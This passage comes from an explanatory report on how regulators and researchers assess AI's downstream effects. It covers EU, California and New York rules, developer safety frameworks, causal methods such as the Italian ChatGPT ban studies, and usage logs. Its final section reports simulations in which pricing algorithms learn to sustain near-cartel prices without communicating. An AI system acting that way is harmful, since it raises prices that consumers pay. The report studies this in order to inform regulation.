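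The digital rights group CDT (2024) nonetheless objected that the list favoured theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood over current, documented harm to fundamental rights.

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cut the compulsory list of risks to five by moving automated AI research under loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination only where it was large-scale and illegal, and removed homogenised knowledge from the entry on manipulation. A separate list of risks that signatories had to consider now included risks to economic stability and human agency, and failures that could occur if a whole system relied on a small number of models.

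The drafters' published criteria for the compulsory list include the legal definition, the nature of the harm, whether major international frameworks already recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how. These criteria are reasonable for a duty that companies must be able to carry out, but they exclude risks that nobody has learned to measure, which leaves developers with less reason to learn how.

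The third draft, from March 2025, caused the biggest dispute. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) describe how it removed discrimination from the compulsory list and changed the second list from "additional" to optional. The optional list included privacy, financial stability and democratic processes. Two of the three writers belonged to the working group on the Code, and the third had helped to draft the AI Act.

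The drafters' legal reason was that a systemic risk has to arise from high-impact capabilities, and they thought most risks to fundamental rights did not. Critics answered that the Act also mentions reach, and that lawmakers had intended to cover harm caused simply by very wide use. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators made this point. The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters' reading, since the phrase about capabilities applies to the risk itself. But capability and reach are harder to separate than either side suggests, since one reason people widely adopt a model is that it is more capable than the last one.

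CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that discrimination would qualify even on the narrow reading. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against people who used it. If that pattern holds, developers cannot assume that discrimination will decline as models improve.

The drafters also thought that other laws, including the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law and the EU's laws on large platforms, dealt better with the optional risks. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each. The strictest rules for AI systems cover only "high-risk" uses, so a product built on a powerful model can fall outside them. Even for high-risk uses, only public authorities and some private companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates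 dominant "gatekeeper" platforms, does not require such an assessment.

Another argument was that companies would find it easier to comply if the Code resembled their existing safety frameworks. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and academics, replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code modelled on those frameworks would have the same gaps. The signatories suspected that the chairs were under pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues offer some support for this, recalling a workshop participant who wanted fewer requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. But one unnamed speaker, quoted by opponents of the draft, is weak evidence of the drafters' motives.

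The final version, published in July 2025, was a compromise. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but the procedure that every signatory follows now includes considering the wider types of risk. The appendix no longer names reliance on a small number of models, though a developer could still include it as a risk to society as a whole. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, as saying that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members of the European Parliament also complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency.

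The effect of the wider duty will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets it. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the drafting chairs, who urged the Commission to apply these obligations only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the Act's threshold for computing power. Their approach would spare smaller developers a heavy burden, but it would also make it easier for a large developer to disregard an effect that comes mainly from having hundreds of millions of users.

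### Elections, rights and the large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) assigns its strictest duties by reach, applying them to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. These companies must assess how their services contribute to the spread of illegal content and affect fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and the wellbeing of minors. The risk does not have to come from an advanced capability, so an old, simple ranking algorithm that fills people's feeds with false claims about voting counts as much as a new one.

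The first published assessments showed how a company can meet a broad duty with a narrow analysis. CDT cites an initial review which found that platforms had concentrated on risks created by their users and paid too little attention to the design of their own services, including their algorithms. This affects the remedy, because a company that blames election falsehoods on dishonest users will hire moderators or delete accounts, but if it blames its ranking system, it may have to change the feature that keeps people on the site. CDT campaigns for stronger rights protection and the review was preliminary, so the finding may not describe every platform fairly. But platforms have a clear incentive to blame their users, and AI developers face a similar one when they choose between blaming misuse and examining their own products.

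The DSA only partly covers AI developers. A company that sells access to a model is outside these duties unless it also runs a large enough platform or search engine. A political campaign that uses a chatbot to text voters might not involve such a platform. The AI Act refers to the possibility that models create systemic risks the DSA does not cover, and CDT cited this in arguing against leaving rights and elections to platform law.

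### Disasters in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 covers far fewer effects than EU law. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also extends whistleblower protections. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

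The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, these incidents include ones involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of a model, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

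The law's "single incident" requirement matters more here than its dollar threshold. In the invented city where rent software cost tenants $2.4 million a month, the yearly loss was $28.8 million. Tenants in 35 such cities would lose just over $1 billion a year, enough to meet the threshold. But that loss is spread over millions of separate rent payments, and a higher rent is not obviously "damage" to property. The same problem would arise for a chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of a million people. Even if more than 50 of them came to serious harm, no single incident would connect the cases.

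The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a higher casualty threshold than California's law. It concerned the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither state set out to cover effects on prices, jobs or public debate.

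A narrow law is easier to enforce because a regulator can tell fairly easily whether one event has hurt 50 people. State legislators can also address rents and jobs through other laws, such as competition and employment law. But those laws generally do not require an AI developer to look for such effects before release, and the agencies that enforce them may learn about an effect only after it has spread.

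### What the companies have promised

In their frameworks, developers describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. They revise these documents often, so this section compares versions identified by date.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold for property damage is at least a hundred times lower.

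These criteria would exclude most downstream effects, even very large ones. A gradual loss of jobs might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably count as remediable because governments could respond with benefits or retraining. The "net new" criterion tests marginal risk, so like other such tests it can miss a large total effect when many models each add a little.

Coverage of persuasion has varied between companies and over time. OpenAI tracked it as one of four main categories in its first framework, published in 2023. The company removed the category in the 2025 version and left the subject to other measures, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but judged the capability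 too poorly understood for a formal commitment. That version's main thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research, and Anthropic has since revised the policy.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election but might not count as "substantial" under this wording.

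All three companies have signed the EU Code, which commits them to assessing harmful manipulation for models that the EU rules cover, whatever their general frameworks include. This is the clearest case of the law widening what a company has to assess, and it happens because manipulation is on the compulsory list. Developers have more freedom to leave out economic effects, which are not on that list.

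The frameworks can also contain what the AI Office calls "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company may want to go further with its own model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Without that limit, each company could use the others' releases to justify its own.

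Companies also study economic and social effects outside these frameworks. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by the work tasks they involve. OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT in September 2025, and Google DeepMind produced the three-level evaluation scheme. This work can give economists information that only the developers have. But none of the framework versions described here made a release depend on it. A company could find that its model was taking over a large share of clerical work, publish the figures, and release a more capable model the next day without breaking its own rules.

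### Coverage compared

In the table, "must consider" means that a developer has to examine the type of risk but may conclude that it does not meet the legal definition.

| Instrument | Mass-casualty disasters | Manipulation and elections | Discrimination and other rights | Prices, jobs and the economy | Shared knowledge and reliance on a few models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and final Code (2025) | Always assessed for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Harmful manipulation always assessed; other effects on democratic processes must be considered | Must consider | Must consider economic security | Not named; possible as a risk to society as a whole |
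| Digital Services Act | Only through public security and public health | Covered for very large platforms and search engines | Covered for the same services | Not a listed category | Only through effects on public debate |
| California SB 53 | Covered above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, apart from property damage in one incident | Not covered |
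| New York RAISE Act | Covered; amended to resemble SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, apart from large-scale damage in a disaster | Not covered |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Covered for tracked capabilities | Handled by other company policies | Outside the framework | Studied separately | Outside the framework |
| Anthropic policy (October 2024) | Covered mainly for weapons and automated AI research | Acknowledged, without a formal commitment | Outside the framework | Studied separately | Outside the framework |
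| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | Covered for tracked capabilities | Covered if the harm is severe | Outside the framework | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |

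## How can an effect be traced to AI?

Anyone who claims that AI caused a change has to estimate what would have happened without AI, because nobody can observe this counterfactual. Economists have developed several ways to estimate it, and each depends on assumptions that data can make more or less believable but cannot prove.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest approach is to compare the world before and after a system's release. This works only if nothing else would have changed in the meantime. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, then dropped sharply. But del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs show in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) that weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022. Someone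 who compared 2016 with 2023 would wrongly attribute those earlier years of decline to ChatGPT.

A researcher can do better by extending the old trend and measuring how far the site's activity falls below it. This assumes that the old trend would have continued without ChatGPT. But large technology companies also laid off many workers around the time of ChatGPT's release, and programmers without jobs may ask fewer questions. A researcher can't tell from the earlier trend alone how much of the drop was due to the layoffs rather than ChatGPT.

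### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can help. Suppose that questions on a programming site fall from 100 a day to 70 after a chatbot's release. Over the same period, questions on a comparison site, about a subject that the chatbot handles badly, fall from 100 to 90. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the comparison site's change from the exposed site's change:

(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20

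The comparison site's loss of 10 questions is an estimate of the loss caused by everything that affected both sites, such as layoffs or holidays. The other 20 lost questions are the estimated effect of the chatbot.

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) sets out the main assumptions behind this step. "Parallel trends" means both sites would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. "No anticipation" means expecting the chatbot did not change people's behaviour before it was introduced. "No interference" means the chatbot did not affect the comparison site.

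Researchers have argued most about the parallel-trends assumption. They usually check whether the groups moved together before the event, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release. A good match makes the assumption more plausible, but the groups could still have diverged later for some other reason. The result can also depend on whether researchers compare changes in absolute numbers or in percentages. Suppose the comparison site falls from 1,000 questions to 900, and the exposed site started with 100. Without the chatbot, the exposed site would have fallen to zero if it had lost the same number of questions, or to 90 if it had lost the same percentage. Researchers often use percentages or logarithms when groups differ in size, but this choice is a judgement about how the groups would have changed without the event.

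Anticipation is a particular problem for studies of jobs. A company that expects AI to translate its manuals next year may stop hiring translators now, so the "before" figures already contain part of the effect. Anticipation also makes the usual check harder to interpret because, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out, a gap that opens before the event may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both.

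The assumption of no interference is the hardest to defend for a technology that hundreds of millions of people use. If the chatbot caused 5 of the comparison site's 10 lost questions, because a few people there used it too, then other causes account for only 5. Without the chatbot, the exposed site would have fallen only to 95, so the chatbot reduced its questions by 25 and the estimate of 20 is too small. Mealli and Viviens prove that, in general, the method measures the effect on the exposed group minus the spillover onto the comparison group.

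−25 − (−5) = −20

Many other pairs of numbers give the same result. The estimate would also be −20 if the chatbot reduced questions on the exposed site by only 10 and increased them on the comparison site by 10. An estimate of zero could mean that the chatbot had no effect, or that it reduced questions on each site by 30. The researcher cannot distinguish these cases with the data alone, and so needs an outside reason to believe that spillovers are small or run in a particular direction.

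*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) shows how much can depend on the comparison group. It compares articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the same topic with articles that do not. After ChatGPT's release, views and edits of the similar articles hardly changed, while edits of the dissimilar ones rose, so the gap came from a change in the comparison group. The similar articles might also have gained edits if ChatGPT had not existed. Alternatively, editors may have moved from the similar articles to the dissimilar ones, which would be a spillover, or an unrelated burst of interest may have increased editing of the dissimilar articles. Only some of these explanations involve a loss to Wikipedia as a whole.

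A researcher can reduce spillovers by choosing a comparison group that AI barely reaches. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Russian-language and Chinese-language programming sites, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They also used two mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. But people in Russia and China could still reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and the Russian site had other problems after the invasion of Ukraine. Comparison groups that AI affects less also tend to differ more from the affected group in other ways. Such groups become rarer as models improve and spread, and a mathematics forum would be a poor choice today.

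### Synthetic control

When no single country or website resembles the exposed one closely enough, researchers can use the synthetic control method. They build a comparison from several others, choosing weights so that the weighted average matches the exposed unit's history before the event. The estimated effect is the gap between the exposed unit and this average after the event. The method suits cases with one exposed unit and long records, such as a law that a single state passes.

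A researcher who uses synthetic control assumes that the weighted mixture would have kept matching the affected unit without the event, and that the event did not affect the units in the mixture. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that spillovers can bias this method more than difference-in-differences. Suppose a synthetic website consists of 70 percent of site A, 20 percent of site B and 10 percent of site C, and a chatbot reduces the questions on site A by 10 a day. The synthetic site then falls by 7 questions a day, and the researcher underestimates the chatbot's effect by that amount. With a plain average of the three sites, the error would be about 3. This is a problem for studies of AI because the most similar site tends to get the largest weight, and the same chatbot is also most likely to affect it.

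### Italy's ChatGPT ban

People who take up AI early often differ from those who don't, for example by being more productive already. A natural experiment avoids this problem when an outside event determines who has access. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. Italian programmers had not chosen to lose it, so researchers could compare them with programmers in neighbouring countries. The researchers had to assume that nothing else happening in Italy at the time changed programmers' work.

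Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, gave a first answer within three weeks. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of the ban. This figure refers only to the chance that a developer published a new version of a program, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. They tested four measures for each of two groups over those two days, and the other seven results were not statistically significant. If the eight tests were independent and the ban had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about a third.

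Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and four working days on each side of the ban. They found that less experienced developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, while experienced developers' overall output did not change. One possible reason for the beginners' increase is that they had been wasting time on ChatGPT code they could not recognise as faulty.

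*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, and by about 15 percent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently.

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a few days are too short to see the effects on software projects. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they found a similar overall drop in the first week alone. The papers also used different comparison countries and different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted actions per week. The longer study is better evidence about lasting effects, but the disagreement shows that studies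 of even a clean event can reach conflicting results.

After the ban ended, developers' output returned to its earlier level, as we would expect if losing ChatGPT had caused the drop. Bonabi and colleagues also conclude that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as commenting on other people's code, by 9.6 percent, but the evidence for this is weaker. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT, and it rose above its original level only after they got it back, so something else may have caused the rise.

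A ban also doesn't remove all access. Using synthetic control, Kreitmeir and Raschky found in their first paper that Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet blocks. If half of the developers who relied on ChatGPT kept using it through VPNs, the measured effect would be about half the effect of losing it. The availability of rival chatbots also changes what the ban measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Italians could use Claude and Bard during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for the European launches of both. The ban comes close to measuring what chatbots as a whole did for programmers only if those rivals were unavailable; otherwise, it measures what ChatGPT added beyond them. If one chatbot were banned today, its users would mostly switch to another, so the ban would reveal little about the combined effect of all chatbots.

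Most of this research concerns the people who lost access, but *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also traced the ban's effects on others. The researchers compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so that news about the company would affect both. The Italians issued fewer profit forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, a downstream effect on investors who may never have used ChatGPT. Spillovers could bias even this careful comparison. If foreign analysts issued more forecasts to replace the missing Italian ones, the ban would look more damaging to Italian analysts than it was.

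Service failures provide smaller natural experiments. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses ChatGPT outages to study how relying on the chatbot affects students' grades. Students don't choose when the outages happen, and researchers can compare many outages instead of relying on one ban. But an hour-long outage can only show what people do without AI for an hour. Neither a short outage nor a four-week ban can show how a profession changes after ten years with AI, because firms don't redesign jobs or retrain staff for an interruption they expect to end.

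### Randomised trials of people and markets

A randomised trial assigns a tool by chance, so on average the groups differ only in whether they have the tool, and researchers do not have to assume parallel trends. They still have to assume that one person's tool does not affect another person's outcome. This assumption is reasonable when studying how quickly someone writes a letter with a chatbot's help, but much less reasonable when studying how a tool affects rents.

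In the invented city where 60 percent of apartments came under a rent-setting tool, tenants in those buildings paid $32 more a month and all other tenants paid $12 more. Suppose a lottery had decided which landlords got the tool. Even with perfect randomisation, comparing the two groups would give a difference of $20, which leaves out the $12 increase that every tenant pays. Multiplying $20 by the 60 percent of apartments with the tool gives an average increase of $12 per tenant, half of the true $24.

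*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that spillovers onto the comparison group can shrink a measured difference in this way, but can also enlarge it or leave it unchanged. A larger trial in the same city would only estimate the $20 more precisely.

The remedy is to randomise whole markets. If a lottery gives the tool to some cities and not others, the comparison cities have no adopters and their rents do not rise. The difference in average rents is then the full $24. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a two-stage design that gives more detail by randomising groups and then individuals within them. In this example, one lottery would assign each city a share of apartments that get the tool, such as 0, 30 or 60 percent, and another would choose the landlords.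 Researchers could then measure the spillover as the rent increase for tenants whose landlords did not get the tool, which would be zero in cities with no adoption, $6 in those with 30 percent and $12 in those with 60 percent.

Trials of this kind need many markets. Suppose monthly rents in different cities typically drift apart by about $40 during the trial for reasons unrelated to the tool. With ten cities in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about $18 between the groups' averages, which could easily hide or exaggerate an effect of $24. With 50 cities in each group, the typical gap falls to $8. Adding more apartments in the same cities would hardly reduce the gap.

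Local markets also affect one another. Tenants may move to a cheaper city nearby, and a landlord may own buildings in both cities. Some downstream effects occur in a single global market. Phone makers everywhere buy memory chips from the same few suppliers, so nobody can randomise which countries are exposed to AI's demand for chips. Where markets are local, a supplier that already launches its product city by city could choose the order by lottery. This would cost the supplier little, and outside researchers would learn far more than from a launch that starts in the cities where rents are rising fastest.

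### Measuring an intermediate step

A study can have a good comparison group and still measure the wrong thing. Programming is a good example because software is developed in stages, and computers keep records of most of them. A developer writes code, saves changes in bundles called commits, asks colleagues to check them through a "pull request", and then publishes a release that people can install.

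In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these stages. AI tools raised commits by up to 180 percent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent. The figure for releases excludes the most autonomous tools because they cannot publish software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Without those tools, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps had become more common but people's total use of new apps had not increased.

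They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as checking. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. Suppose that 1 percent more code at first raises the next stage's output by 0.5 percent. If AI then supplied unlimited code and people worked no harder, the model implies that the next stage's output could grow at most by a factor of:

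(1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Even an unlimited amount of code would increase output at the next stage by at most 26 percent. This limit would be higher if AI also did the checking, so the estimate describes how people worked with the tools in the study and may not hold for later tools.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was an increase of 46 percent at the level of AI use in April 2026. Someone who compared only the averages before and after would have attributed the whole 109 percent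 rise to AI.

Even this figure depends on the method. The same monthly comparison gives an average gain of about 22 percent over the whole period after developers adopted AI. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI give gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with experience. They are confident that AI raised output but much less sure of the size of the increase.

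The company's target also did not capture a change in how people checked the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews covered much of the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but little evidence about security flaws that nobody has found yet. An assessor who counted pull requests would see a success but would need different data to judge whether customers got safer software.

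The heavier reviewing load could also bias the estimate of output. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. If this left developers who did not use AI with less time to write code, their colleagues' AI use lowered their output, making AI users look more productive by comparison. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) describes the general case, in which spillovers in the opposite direction to the direct effect make the estimate larger.

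Demirer and colleagues avoided some of this contamination by comparing each AI user with a similar developer from one year earlier. They chose this comparison mainly because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. However, anything else that changed during the year may look like an effect of AI. They tested for this by applying the same method to programming tools without AI.

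Assessors of harm also have to choose between measuring intermediate steps and measuring final outcomes. The share of rent recommendations that landlords accept is easy to record, but tenants care about the rent they pay. Similarly, counting misleading political messages doesn't show how many votes they changed. Intermediate measures can give an early warning, as long as the assessor also checks how much of the change reaches the people it could harm.

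### Usage logs, incident databases and AI-text detectors

All of these methods require data on who used AI and what happened afterwards. AI companies hold the most detailed records of use. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports based on their logs, which can show what tasks people bring to a chatbot and how this changes over time. The reports cover millions of conversations, a scale no survey could match.

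One AI company's usage logs cover only its own customers. A person who switches to a rival looks like someone who has given up AI, and if programmers like the company's product, programming will look like AI's main use. The company also decides which categories to publish. Most importantly for downstream effects, a log usually ends with the conversation. It may show that a user asked for help with a job application, but not whether the user got the job or who missed out on it. Logs also leave out non-users, so they provide no comparison group by themselves.

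Logs are much more useful when researchers can link them to records of outcomes. Demirer and colleagues combined confidential data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, with developers' public activity. For other companies' tools, they had to rely on traces such as a settings file that users of Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes leave in their projects. This method misses developers who leave no such file, and most of the analysis excludes private projects. A study by He and colleagues used a company's own logs but still could not separate the effects of successive AI models. When the researchers tested a fake model release in August 2025, a month without a real one, it seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did. Each real release had coincided with a general rise in AI use. The researchers doubt that records of exactly which model each person used would solve the problem. This is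 a serious difficulty for any rule that requires an AI developer to report what its newest model adds.

Incident databases start from the harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, many of them from the news. Such collections help people discover kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, but they are poor at measuring how common a harm is, because journalists prefer cases that are new, dramatic and easy to blame on AI. The number of reports also means little without knowing how much the systems are used. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported harm falls by a third. Many downstream effects are never reported as incidents. A tenant whose rent rises by $12 because other landlords use a pricing tool has no reason to suspect AI, and journalists have nothing to report.

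When researchers have neither logs nor reports, they can look for AI in the text itself. A detector estimates whether a person or a model wrote a passage, but it can miss AI text and flag human text. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. Among 10,000 texts, 200 of them written by AI, it would flag 160 AI texts and 98 human ones. More than a third of the flagged texts would be human-written, even though the detector rarely flags human writing. Errors may also be more common for some groups, such as people who write in a second language.

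For a study of a whole website or profession, false accusations matter less, because a researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total. If this detector flags 9 percent of texts, the true share of AI text is:

(0.09 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 10 percent

The correction becomes inaccurate when models change. If the detector catches only half of the texts that newer models write, the same 9 percent implies that AI wrote about 16 percent of the texts. AI use could grow by more than half without changing the detector's figure.

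Some researchers look at word choice across many texts instead of judging each one. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) does this for the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The approach avoids accusing individual writers, but people who read a lot of AI text may start using words typical of it in their own writing. Text also reveals only some kinds of AI use. *AI Meets the Classroom* measures how closely students' answers resemble ChatGPT's, which can identify copied work but not a student who asked ChatGPT to explain the topic and then wrote the answer alone.

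AI detectors are more reliable for checking another method's results than for counting AI-written texts directly. Bertomeu and colleagues used them to confirm that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. The detector does not have to be right about every report, because if it wrongly flags the same small share of human writing before and during the ban, those errors cancel out when the researchers calculate the change. They would not cancel out if the ban led analysts to write in a different style or to edit AI text more heavily to hide it.

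## What do AI systems do to prices and jobs?

Competition law forbids rival firms from agreeing on high prices. If they reach those prices without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion, authorities have usually been lenient, partly because this is very hard for people to do. It may be easier for software, which many sellers now use to set their prices. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

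### How algorithms can learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms each left pricing to a learning algorithm. In every period, the algorithms simultaneously chose from 15 prices, simulated customers responded, and each algorithm received its own profit as feedback. The algorithms had no advance information about demand and could not send each other messages. Each stored only the last pair of prices, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 different situations.

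The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and price, which here means 3,375 numbers. Each number estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the algorithm updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

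The value of α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ determines how much later profit counts. If α is 0.15, an old estimate of 100 and a new result of 120 combine to give 103. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. A session ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

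They measured the outcome on a scale from ordinary competition to a perfect cartel:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the settings, and 85 percent in the version Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. It fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, still well above the competitive level.

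An invented example shows why undercutting a rival may not pay. Two shops each earn $150 a day at a high price, and a shop that undercuts the other earns $180 for one day. The other shop then cuts its price too, and both earn $110 a day for five days before prices recover. Compared with keeping the high price, the first shop gains $30 and then loses $200, so its owner would undercut only if they thought no further than the first day.

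The algorithms behaved much like the second owner. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight the algorithms gave to later profit, the gain fell to as little as 16 percent. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no record of past prices and so could not respond to a cut. The researchers also forced one algorithm to lower its price for a single period. The other lowered its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. More than 95 percent of the time, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the algorithm that made it.

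### Punishment or mistake?

Calvano and colleagues interpreted the algorithms' response to a price cut as punishment. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing firms that undercut the others, so this interpretation made the algorithms look like a cartel.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced cut. It then tested the algorithms with learning switched off and concluded that the response does not show why prices stay high. This fits a result in the original paper, where prices in 92 percent of sessions returned to their long-run level from any starting point, including starting points where both algorithms had moved away from it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that high prices last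 because the algorithms never try undercutting, even though it would be profitable. That can't be the full explanation if the original paper's calculations are right. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm's strategy was already the best possible reply to the other's, and in the rest the missed profit averaged about half a percent or less.

Pricing software can also keep prices high by underestimating how much customers care about price. Suppose a petrol station raises its price by 5 cents. It loses 20 of every 100 customers if the station across the road keeps its price the same, but only 4 if that station raises its price at about the same time. A tool that ignores the rival's price will then underestimate the effect of the increase on demand, and may recommend another. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple tools, which estimate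 demand and then choose the most profitable price, can reach high prices in broadly this way without any threats. The firms' algorithms do not need to be exactly synchronised.

Calvano and colleagues expected firms to get rid of algorithms that were bad at maximising profit, but two firms have little reason to look for a mistake that raises profits for both.

Drivers pay the same extra cents whichever explanation is right, but the difference matters to an authority that wants to test pricing software, because a test only for punishment would pass a tool that misjudges demand. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes a definition of non-collusive behaviour that would let regulators identify both problems.

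### Doubts about the simulations

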